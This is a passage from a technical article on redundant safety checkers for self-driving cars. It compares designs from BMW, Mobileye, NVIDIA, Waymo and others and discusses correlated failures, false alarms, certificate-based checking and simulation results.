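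In an earlier paper from the same group, *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue for checking trajectories during the drive because every traffic situation is different, and even after grouping similar ones there would be too many to verify in advance. A check during the drive has to deal only with the current situation. This is an advantage in rare emergencies, because the check does not depend on earlier examples of the situation, only on correct positions and valid limits on movement.

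The check must also finish in time. In a separate paper, Pek notes that existing methods were still too slow for planners that update 20 or more times a second, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds for each check. Many of them also offered no alternative when a trajectory failed. *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Gruber and Althoff, describes a method that starts with a coarse calculation, which overestimates the reachable areas, and refines it for as long as computing time remains. If time runs out in heavy traffic, the checker still has a valid answer. It may then reject a safe trajectory, but the lack of time does not cause it to accept an unsafe one.

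Later work applies the method to newer kinds of planner. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system in which a large language model proposes driving decisions and reachability analysis checks them. The system computes fail-safe solutions in parallel, each ending in a state that stays safe indefinitely. It also removes future positions too close to the vehicle ahead, so it combines a following-distance rule with reachable areas.

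### Hidden areas and missed objects

Reachability analysis can also cover road users that the sensors cannot see. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) represent an obstacle by a range of possible positions and speeds instead of one measured value. The checker can then calculate where a vehicle could go if one were just out of view behind a building. They tested the approach in three scenarios.

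A rough calculation shows how much caution this can require. Suppose a car drives past parked vans, and a pedestrian could step out from behind any of them and reach the car's path in half a second. The car takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It can drive on if it is close enough to pass within that half second, but otherwise it has to stop in time. In the worst case it is exactly half a second away, so at speed v its stopping distance, 0.3·v + v²/14, must be no more than 0.5·v. The highest speed that allows this is 2.8 metres per second, about 6 miles per hour.

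A robotaxi service could not drive past every row of parked vehicles at a jogging pace. To let its cars go faster, a developer can assume that pedestrians rarely step out without looking, or that they move more slowly. Passing each parked van then carries some risk, because the checker no longer guarantees that the car will avoid a pedestrian who does step out without looking or who moves faster than assumed. The developer faces the same decision with RSS, because its rule on poor visibility also needs an assumption about how fast a hidden person or car might appear.

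The checker can treat the area behind a van as possibly occupied, because the van blocks its sensors' view. But if a pedestrian stands in plain view and perception fails to detect them, the checker treats that spot as empty. Allowances for measurement error don't help, because they only enlarge the area around objects that perception has already detected. To correct a missed detection, the car needs another source of information about what is on the road.

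### Voting between sensors

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 has several such sources. It drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour, and the driver may look away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains the system's design with a simplified example in which a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane.

In the example, a "comfort channel" does the normal driving. Camera, lidar and radar each feed a separate safety channel, which tracks objects and checks whether any of them is inside the car's lane and closer than a safe distance. That distance depends on speed and includes margins for errors in perception and control. The car brakes if at least two of the three channels request an emergency stop, so one faulty channel cannot cause an unnecessary stop or prevent a necessary one. Each channel uses a neural network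 trained on its own data, which reduces the chance that all three have the same weakness.

But the three channels share the brakes and an estimate of where the lane is, which comes from the camera and from map and satellite data. If that estimate is wrong by half a lane, all three channels could detect the stopped vehicle and still place it outside the car's path. Werling and colleagues leave errors in the lane estimate out of the example for simplicity.

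The production car's comfort channel combines data from all the sensors and takes safety limits into account. If the car violates two or more safety limits, each calculated from a single sensor channel, it switches to a fallback trajectory. BMW's design therefore requires more than one sensor channel to indicate a problem, whereas a single checker like Zoox's can act alone.

Requiring two votes reduces false stops. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said in a 2025 talk that if any one of three sensors could trigger the brakes, the car would brake unnecessarily about three times as often (reported in Driving Vision News, *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*). But if only the radar detects a pedestrian in dark clothing, the other two channels outvote it.

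### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Voting works for a decision with two possible answers, such as whether to brake, but fails when three systems propose three different paths or three different shapes for the lane ahead. For these cases, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose a primary-guardian-fallback scheme in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. The primary and the fallback each produce an answer, such as a trajectory, and the guardian checks only whether the primary's answer is valid. The car uses the primary's answer if it is valid and the fallback's if it isn't.

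The guardian's decision is final, so there is never a tie. In Mobileye's example for braking, the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, it follows the lidar, which must agree with one of them, so the result is the same as a majority vote.

When only one of the three systems is wrong, the car still follows a good path. If the primary proposes a path into a pedestrian and the guardian rejects it, the fallback takes over. If the guardian rejects a good path by mistake, the car switches to the fallback's path, which should also be good. This is a clear advantage over a checker that mainly brakes, because a false intervention need not stop the car suddenly in traffic. But if the primary and the guardian both miss the pedestrian, the scheme fails even if the fallback has detected them,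 because the car never switches to the fallback's path.

In Mobileye's description, once the guardian rejects the primary system's trajectory, the car follows the fallback's trajectory, which the guardian does not check. The Carnegie Mellon design described earlier gives the fallback its own checker, and Zoox's checker tests the planner's contingent trajectory before using it. Mobileye relies instead on the fallback being a capable driving system in its own right. Its claim that the combined failure rate falls with the square of each system's rate depends on the systems failing independently.

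Mobileye has done more than most companies to separate its systems. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one that drives with only cameras and one that drives with only radar and lidar. Each system builds its own complete picture of everything that matters on the road. Many other cars merge data from all their sensors into one picture, so an error in the merging affects every later step. Mobileye combines its two systems in the production vehicle, with the cameras as the "backbone". In December 2020, Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* already described them as completely separate self-driving systems.

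Two systems are not enough to fill three roles, and neither the blog post nor the slides explain which sensors the guardian uses when it judges a full trajectory. The slides describe automatic labelling of training data, in which software marks the objects in a recording using better sensors and knowledge of what happened next. If Mobileye trains both systems on the same labels, both could miss a type of object that the labelling software always misses.

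### NVIDIA's learned driver and classical safety stack

The chip company NVIDIA also runs two systems in parallel, but they use different methods. Its DRIVE AV software, which drives the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, includes an end-to-end model that learns from human driving and turns sensor data directly into a trajectory. A "classical" stack with separate perception and planning stages runs alongside it. The end-to-end model does the main driving, while the classical stack adds redundancy and limits, which NVIDIA describes as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking.

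Mobileye has argued for nearly the opposite arrangement. In their slides, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that a model trained to imitate people reproduces common mistakes rather than rare correct behaviour. For example, most drivers roll through a stop sign, so the model learns to as well. Mobileye also has an end-to-end component, but the slides describe it as a redundant part with a relatively short time between failures. The two companies sell competing products, and neither has published a comparison on the same roads.

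According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), the car picks whichever of the two systems' paths is safer and more comfortable. Sarah Tariq, NVIDIA's vice president of autonomous driving software, said that it usually picks the end-to-end model's path. Constellation Research reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also named a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the software. This evaluator may make the choice, but NVIDIA's product descriptions do not include the rule for choosing.

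The rule could matter a great deal in an emergency. Suppose the end-to-end model brakes for a pedestrian whom the classical stack has missed. If the evaluator scores both paths using the classical stack's list of objects, the braking looks unnecessary and uncomfortable, and the car may drive on. The second system would then have made the car less safe. A checker that can only replace a path with a more cautious one avoids this problem, although it will brake unnecessarily more often. NVIDIA may have built in a similar preference for caution, but this is unclear from its descriptions.

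It is also unclear how much the two stacks share. NVIDIA promises redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, but RoboHorizon reports that both stacks run on a single chip in the CLA and that the car has no lidar. A failure of that chip would stop both stacks. This would be less serious than in a robotaxi, because the CLA's driver has to supervise the system. According to NVIDIA's safety report, the system in a supervised car may hand control back to the driver after a failure, whereas an unsupervised car must continue safely until it reaches a state of minimal risk.

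Turing Post notes that "Halos" is NVIDIA's name for its whole safety programme, from chips to inspection, but that an NVIDIA executive has also used it for the classical stack alone. A carmaker that advertises Halos may therefore not mean that its car has a second driving system. For unsupervised robotaxis, NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs the company's driving model, Alpamayo, with "independent safety checks", but again doesn't give the rule for resolving disagreements between them.

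### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every trajectory the main driving system proposes for collision risks and for breaches of physical limits and traffic laws. The layer uses AI, including reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding good outcomes. It is therefore not a small set of fixed rules like RSS, even though Waymo calls it a "hard backstop".

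A learned checker can judge paths that simple rules handle badly, such as one past a road crew. But its developers have to test it much as they test the planner, because they cannot prove that it will catch every dangerous path.

Waymo calls the layer independent but does not say which sensors it uses. The model that generates the trajectories also supplies signals for validating them. If the layer relied only on that model for its view of the road, it would miss any pedestrian the model missed. Waymo also does not explain what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory. The car might generate a new one, use one prepared in advance, or brake.

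### What the systems duplicate and share

The four companies duplicate different parts of the driving system, and the parts they share determine which errors can get past the second system.

| Design | Duplicated | Shared | Who decides in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, simplified example | Sensing, tracking and distance checks | Lane estimate, brakes | Two of three sensor channels |
| Mobileye | Complete driving systems with different sensors | Possibly training labels | The guardian |
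| NVIDIA, in the CLA | Perception and planning, by different methods | One chip, probably the sensors | An evaluator with an undisclosed rule |
| Waymo | The judgement of each trajectory | Possibly perception | The validation layer; the replacement path is undisclosed |

If a primary planner overlooks a pedestrian in plain view, Mobileye's design has, in principle, the best chance of catching the error, because a second system observes the same scene with different sensors. BMW's three channels offer a similar benefit, but only in motorway traffic jams. For NVIDIA's and Waymo's designs, the outcome depends on details the companies have not published. Zoox's checker has its own perception, but it may use the same sensors as the planner.

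Duplicating more of the system creates new problems. Hanselaar and colleagues, who compared published architectures, note that a second picture of the road can expose errors in the main one only if the two don't fail at the same time, and that it makes the car sensitive to false alarms. Combining the free space from both pictures reduces those alarms, but the two development teams may then start to build their systems around each other. A third picture, from a different kind of sensor, improves the chance of detecting an error but adds cost, computing load and another system that can be wrong.

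## Reliability theory: how much a second system can add

Suppose a primary planner proposes a trajectory that would cause an avoidable collision once in every 10,000 hours of driving, and a collision checker misses 1% of those trajectories. If the two systems fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so a dangerous trajectory gets past both once in a million hours, 100 times less often than without the checker. Mobileye's case for redundancy relies on the same multiplication.

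However, the 1% miss rate has to hold for the planner's errors in particular. Planners probably make more errors in heavy rain, in glare and around unfamiliar objects, and a checker is likely to have trouble in the same conditions. Suppose 30% of the planner's errors arise in conditions where the checker fails half the time, and the checker misses 1% of the rest. It then misses 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 15.7%, of the planner's errors, and the gain drops from 100-fold to about 6-fold. These figures are illustrative, but 15 of the 15.7 percentage points come from the conditions where both systems struggle, so improving the checker there would help most.

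| Version of the example | Planner errors missed | Gain in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Checker misses 1% in all conditions | 1% | 100-fold |
| 30% of errors arise in shared difficult conditions | 15.7% | 6.4-fold |
| Same, but checker misses only 0.1% in ordinary conditions | 15.1% | 6.6-fold |
| Same as the second row, but checker fails a quarter of the time in difficult conditions | 8.2% | 12-fold |

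Making the checker ten times better in ordinary conditions achieves almost nothing here. Halving its failures in the difficult conditions nearly doubles the gain.

An ordinary test could easily hide the problem. If the difficult conditions make up 1% of driving, a test on randomly chosen hazards would show the checker missing about 1.5% of them. Multiplying the two systems' failure rates would then predict a 67-fold gain, about ten times the real gain.

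### Where shared failures come from

Some sensor problems affect only one system. Low sun can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes other faults that defeat redundancy. If the calibration is wrong, objects appear in the wrong place although every sensor seems to be working. Software can also freeze or delay a sensor's data before the car combines it with data from other sensors. If the planner and the checker both get their data downstream of such a fault, they will share the same error.

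The same cause can also produce an error and weaken the response meant to correct it. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes to a stop when its steering control fails. If a slippery road caused the steering failure, the brakes will work badly too. They conclude that using different types of sensor reduces the influence of shared conditions but cannot eliminate it.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

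Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programmers working separately make different mistakes. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more, comparing each program's 241 outputs on each test with those of a carefully tested reference program.

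Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded in more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, about 127 such tests would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 tests because of this, and another failed 37, all of which the first also failed. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. The students found the same parts of the problem hard, and Knight and Leveson don't blame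 the specification for these errors.

The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that multiple versions may still help, but less than they would if their failures were independent.

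*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found a similar result. The agents were given the same specification and produced 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the possible trios never failed.

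In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied programs written by twelve language models for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all three. A company whose planner and checker teams use the same AI coding model may therefore get less diversity than it expects. However, the programs in all these experiments performed the same task, while a checker and a planner have different tasks, which should reduce the mistakes they share.

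### Why "possibly perfect" is better than "very reliable"

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain results like Knight and Leveson's by differences in difficulty. Some situations are harder than others for any system, so if one system has just failed, the situation is probably a hard one and the other is more likely to fail too. For two systems A and B with average failure probabilities p_A and p_B,

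P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the chances that systems A and B fail in a given situation. The covariance measures how much the two chances rise and fall together. In the example where 1% of driving is in difficult conditions, the covariance makes joint failures about ten times as frequent as the product alone would give.

The covariance is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. At one planner error per 10,000 hours, a company needs 300,000 hours of driving to collect 30 errors. Thirty errors would usually be enough to distinguish a checker that misses 1% of them from one that misses 16%, but not from one that misses 2%. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the much lower failure rates that life-critical systems need.

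Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by claiming that one of the systems is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail dangerously, however long it runs. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

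Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails on a given demand, and p_B the chance that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that its design contains a fault. Both can fail on the same demand only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. Whether the simple system's design contains a fault doesn't depend on the demand, so a failure of the complex system on a hard demand doesn't make such a fault any more likely. The chance that both fail is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

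This permits multiplication without assuming that the two systems *fail* independently. It does require knowing p_A and p_B, and in practice an assessor has only beliefs about them. Someone who sees the complex system fail in testing might suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, and so lose confidence in the simple one too. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with an extra probability, C, that something defeats both systems:

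P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

In their example, p_A is 1 in 1,000, p_B is 1 in 100 and C is 1 in 100,000, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. Making both systems ten times better would still leave the total slightly above 1 in 100,000, because C would not change. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" system in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but the assessor's beliefs about the two systems still depend on each other.

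This argument could apply to some parts of a car's checker. A program that calculates a minimum following distance is short enough to prove correct. The argument does not extend to perception, because no proof can establish that a detector will recognise every pedestrian. Littlewood and Rushby write that "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors", and they treat the match between what a monitor measures and what is actually happening as a matter of reliability, since it varies from one situation to the next.

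In 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. An onboard monitor, working exactly as specified, treated roll rates that high as impossible and therefore as evidence of a faulty data connection. It triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

Zoox's checker uses deep learning, so it is probably too complex to count as possibly perfect. If so, Zoox can't simply multiply the planner's and checker's failure rates, and needs evidence about how often the checker misses the planner's actual errors.

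### A better planner can make the checker less useful

That evidence can also go out of date. Suppose that, in the example with shared difficult conditions, the developer eliminates 90% of the planner's errors in ordinary conditions. The planner now makes 63% fewer errors overall. But the checker was already catching nearly all of the eliminated errors, so the number that get past both systems drops by only 4%. The unchanged checker now misses 41% of the remaining errors.

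In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They saved a neural network at five stages of its training and let each version drive a car through 2,400 scenarios. A separate checker used lidar and conventional software to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. They replayed each run and, if it had ended in a crash, let the checker brake during the last two seconds to see whether it would have prevented the crash.

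The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic:** crashes per km without the checker | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Crashes the checker prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the checker | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles:** crashes per km without the checker | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Crashes the checker prevented | 75% | 60% |
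| Crashes per km with the checker | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In heavier traffic, the later network crashed 26% less often than the earlier one on its own, but 18% more often with the checker. The earlier network's mistakes happened to be ones that the checker could correct. Assuming that the checker would be as effective with the later network as with the earlier one would have underestimated the later car's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all the traffic levels.

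The simulated car crashed every few kilometres even after training, so Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect can occur, not as a forecast for real vehicles. Because it can occur, a company can't assume that its checker's test results still hold after a planner update, and needs to test the two together each time.

### Ten chances a second to be wrong

The simulated checker also raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of its checks. At ten checks a second, that is a false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds, which would make a real car undrivable.

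Even a far better checker would stop the car needlessly much more often than it was needed. If it makes ten checks a second and raises one false alarm per million checks, it stops the car unnecessarily every 100,000 seconds, or about every 28 hours. If the car really needs the checker once in 10,000 hours, there are about 360 false stops for each real need. A fleet that drives 1,000 hours a day would have about 36 false stops daily. Reducing the ratio to one false stop per real need would require a false alarm rate of one in 360 million checks.

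A better planner doesn't reduce the checker's false alarms. It gives the checker fewer chances to miss something, but almost all driving is safe, so there are just as many chances for a false alarm. Littlewood and Rushby find that a 1-in-1,000 chance that a monitor is imperfect can be good enough for missed interventions. They suggest a target as strict as one in a million for false interventions, unless false alarms do little harm or testing shows that they are rare.

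Whether 360 false stops are worth one real intervention depends on the consequences of each. If one false stop in 1,000 leads to a collision from behind, the false stops cause 0.36 collisions for each real intervention. That might be acceptable if the checker prevents a pedestrian's death, but not if it mostly prevents scraped bumpers. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes separate figures for the safety a monitor adds, the danger that remains and the loss of availability, which would let readers make this comparison.

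The usual remedy for false alarms is persistence, meaning that the checker brakes only after several alarms in a row. This helps less than it would if false alarms were independent, because a cloud of steam or a reflection is usually still there a tenth of a second later. With independent alarms, requiring two in a row would reduce false stops to one in about 3,000 years. The table assumes that one check in a million starts a false alarm, and that each alarm has an even chance of lasting until the next check. The last column is for a car travelling at 13 metres per second that, without the delay of waiting for more alarms, could just have stopped in time by braking at 7 metres per second squared.

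| Alarms needed in a row | Time between false stops | Added delay | Distance travelled meanwhile | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 hours | None | None | No impact |
| 2 | 56 hours | 0.1 s | 1.3 m | 4.3 m/s |
| 3 | 111 hours | 0.2 s | 2.6 m | 6.0 m/s |
| 5 | 444 hours | 0.4 s | 5.2 m | 8.5 m/s |

Requiring five alarms before braking still leaves more than 20 false stops for every necessary one, and the car hits the obstacle at about 19 miles per hour. The delay from waiting for them matters only in sudden emergencies, because otherwise the checker can count five alarms before it has to brake.

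Requiring persistent detections can also cause misses. If the checker detects a real pedestrian in 90% of checks, independently each time, it has only a 59% chance of detecting the pedestrian five times in a row. Requiring any four detections out of five raises the chance of meeting the requirement to 92%, but also lets through more false alarms.

Designers can go too far in suppressing false alarms. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms.

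### "Choose two"

Jackson and colleagues, in their work on Certified Control at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, argue that a conventional checker with its own perception can have any two of the three properties it should have, but not all three. It should be *verifiable* (simple enough to prove correct or test exhaustively), *tolerant* (intervening only when necessary) and *sensitive* (preventing collisions across a wide range of normal conditions).

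Their example is a lidar in falling snow. A simple checker might brake whenever more than a certain share of the lidar points are too close. If the limit is 10%, it could miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. A limit low enough to catch the motorcycle will also make the checker brake for snowflakes. To tell them apart, the checker needs software that recognises snow, so it is no longer simple. The problem is worse with cameras, because recognising objects in an image generally takes a neural network.

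This argument relies on examples and doesn't prove that the combination is impossible. Jackson and colleagues also accept that a checker without all three properties can be useful, though it can't guarantee safety. One of their examples is automatic emergency braking, which may brake too late to avoid a crash. Zoox seems to have given up verifiability to get a checker that is more tolerant and sensitive.

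### Making the planner prove its case

Certified Control removes perception from the checker. The planner has to submit each proposed action with a certificate containing sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the planner can select from them but can't alter them.

For example, to drive straight ahead, the planner submits a set of lidar points. Each point shows that the laser beam travelled to that spot without hitting anything. The checker confirms that every point is beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points span the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small. If the gaps are at most 10 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres high, no object larger than that in both directions can be within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked at least one beam.

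In snow, the planner uses its complex software to identify the snowflakes and leaves out their points. The checker doesn't need to verify this classification. If the planner misclassifies a fallen branch as snow, removing the branch's points leaves a gap, and the checker rejects the certificate.

The same thing happens if the planner overlooks a pedestrian standing in the lane. The pedestrian's lidar points are too close to include, and leaving them out creates a hole. Because the planner has to show that the lane is empty, the scheme solves much of the missed-object problem that rules such as RSS leave unsolved.

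Jackson and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The checker accepted certificates when the way was clear behind the confetti, and rejected them when the planner had wrongly filtered out the cables. The checker took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the part of the planner that filtered the snow and built the certificate, including its libraries. The researchers proved the checker's code correct by hand and used a theorem prover to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. The car didn't sign its lidar data, but in a separate test, signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds.

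They also built a certificate for lane markings, which they tested on recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance program. The checker checked whether the proposed lane lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. It caught several errors, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. But it also rejected good lines when the paint had faded or queueing cars hid them. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which the researchers consider too slow for a production car.

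### Objections to certificates

The lidar certificate deals only with the size and position of objects, so the checker can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. It can also miss a tall, thin object such as a pole, because the proof covers only objects that exceed the gaps in both width and height. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

The certificate also covers only the current state of the lane. A pedestrian walking towards the kerb isn't in the lane yet, so the planner can correctly certify that the lane is clear. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car that needs 12 metres to stop, the next certificate fails, but too late to avoid a collision by braking. The researchers suggest adding rules like those of RSS to cover crossing traffic. The checker would then need evidence of where other road users are and how fast they are moving, which is harder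 to provide than evidence of empty space.

An empty road could also be a problem. A lidar records a point only when its beam hits something within range. On a long, straight road, beams at bumper height may hit nothing, which leaves the planner without the points it needs to prove that the lane is clear. The trials with the model car did not address this.

The checker can also intervene falsely, because it stops the car whenever the planner fails to produce a valid certificate, even if the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit that this is harder to defend when stopping is itself dangerous. They suggest letting evidence accumulate over several camera or lidar frames, which would reduce false stops as requiring several alarms in a row does, but could cause the same delay.

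The scheme also depends on a planner that can supply the specific sensor readings behind its decisions. An end-to-end network may not produce a list of lidar points, but a developer could add a separate program to assemble the certificates. That program could be as complex as necessary, since the checker doesn't rely on it being correct. However, the car would brake unnecessarily each time the program failed to find the evidence for a safe trajectory.

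## Experiments: what happens when a checker is added to a planner

In the simulated trials that counted collisions, adding a checker prevented most of them. But the car often avoided a collision by stopping, and sometimes it failed to start again. *AutoAgent0* (2026), by researchers at four American universities, measured both effects in tests of current driving models.

In the main experiments, the primary planner was SparseDriveV2, an end-to-end model that drives using six cameras. The checker had its own detector, which used another camera, two lidars and four radars, and it took lane positions from a map. The car drove 100 ordinary routes in the simulator CARLA, and the same 100 with something added that was unlikely to have been in the model's training data, such as animals crossing or a wall with a picture of a road on it. The researchers injected no faults, so the collisions came from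 the planner's own mistakes.

The checker predicts how everything nearby will move and gives each trajectory a score:

score = C × A × P × (5T + 5G + 2L)/12

C, T, P and L are each 1 unless a condition below makes them 0. C is 0 if the car would hit a pedestrian within 3 seconds or anything else within 1.5 seconds, and the checker looks further ahead if the car needs longer to stop. T is 0 if the car would come within a second of hitting something, and P is also 0 if that is a pedestrian. L is 0 if the trajectory ends far from the middle of a lane. A is 1 if the trajectory ends on the road, 0.5 if it ends on the shoulder and 0 if it ends beyond the shoulder. G measures progress from 0 to 1. A trajectory needs a score of 0.43 to pass.

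A trajectory therefore always fails if a collision is predicted, but it can pass despite a near miss with another vehicle, because the score can still reach 7/12 (0.58) when T is 0.

| Version | Collisions per 100 routes | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 44.5 | 63.4% |
| With the checker, which can only brake | 9.5 | 60.0% |
| With corrected detections as well | 5.0 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 14.5 | 83.4% |
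| Same, but with perfect detection | 11.0 | 90.3% |

The checker alone prevented 79% of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded. A route also fails if the vehicle stands still until time runs out. The next version compared camera and lidar data to find missed objects and remove false detections, which improved both results.

The recovery manoeuvres let the car drive round an obstacle or back away from it. More routes succeeded, but the collision rate nearly tripled, because a moving car has more chances to hit something. The version that mostly stops would have looked better in a comparison based on collisions alone.

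### How strict to be

*AutoAgent0* also varied the pass mark on 34 of the routes, using the full system.

| Pass mark | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 29 |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 28 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 22 |

The strictest checker prevented every collision and left 12 of the 34 cars stranded. The differences between pass marks of 0.40 and 0.45 are only two or three collisions and could easily be chance. The rise in stranded cars at 0.60 and above is clearer and may come from the scoring formula. A trajectory that makes no progress scores at most 7/12, so a pass mark of 0.60 rejects even a sensible decision to wait. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that an overcautious monitor can freeze the car.

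The researchers then put six other monitors behind the same planner, and all six reduced the share of successful routes. The planner alone succeeded on 63.8% of the 160 routes in this comparison. Adding a safe-distance rule based on RSS lowered this to 55.6%, and adding a monitor that slowed the car when the planner's scores were uncertain lowered it to 46.3%. The full system succeeded on 83.8%.

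This comparison is weaker evidence for the new system than it looks. The system's developers built the rival versions, drove each route once, and let a rival's trajectory replace the planner's only if it scored higher on the new system's own formula. In one run with animals crossing the road, the RSS rule called for braking, but the planner's path scored higher, so the car drove on and hit them. Mobileye's RSS, by contrast, requires the car to brake once the gap is too small.

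The uncertainty monitor failed because it needed three warnings in a row before it would slow the car. When a pedestrian stood in the lane, the warning didn't last that long, so the monitor didn't slow the car, and the car hit the pedestrian.

### How much depends on the planner

The full system helped weaker planners more. It raised the share of successful routes from 32% to 69% with UniAD, a model from 2023, but only from 85% to 90.3% with BridgeDrive, a much better model. Nearly all of BridgeDrive's gain came from the unusual routes. This fits the earlier finding by Terrosi and colleagues that a better-trained network leaves a checker fewer errors that it can correct. But BridgeDrive also supplied the checker's basic detector, so the two systems had more in common than in the other pairings. That overlap could also explain the smaller gain, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

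Some of the gain may also have come from training extra detectors for pedestrians and fixed obstacles on 4,351 frames from CARLA, the simulator in which the developers then tested the system. In a second test without those detectors, on 280 scenarios in a more realistic simulator, SparseDriveV2's success rate still rose from 48.8% to 63.6%. In scenarios based on crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, it rose only from 43.3% to 50%. The share of driving that met limits on harsh acceleration and turning fell from 93.4% to 76%, so passengers would have noticed the interventions.

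### Braking, steering and obeying

A replacement trajectory can also cause a collision. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) paired TransFuser++, an end-to-end model from 2023, with a rule-based planner. A component between the two adds up the risks along the model's path, including hitting a vehicle, leaving the lane or entering a junction without right of way. If the highest value exceeds a threshold, the rule-based planner takes over.

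One paper tested a driving model with and without a second planner when another vehicle ran a red light. The tests varied the junction, the distances and speeds, and whether the other vehicle was an ambulance or an ordinary car. In 160 runs, the driving model alone hit the other vehicle 48 times. With the second planner, the car hit it only 5 times, but hit a tree or a fence in 7 other runs. Total collisions fell by 75%. The paper reports a reduction of 89%, which counts only collisions with vehicles.

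All seven new collisions happened at one junction, where the other vehicle approached from the front. To avoid it, the rule-based planner commanded a sharper turn than the car could make, and the car left the road. The feasibility test in Zoox's patents, or the priority they give to braking along the planner's path, might have prevented these collisions.

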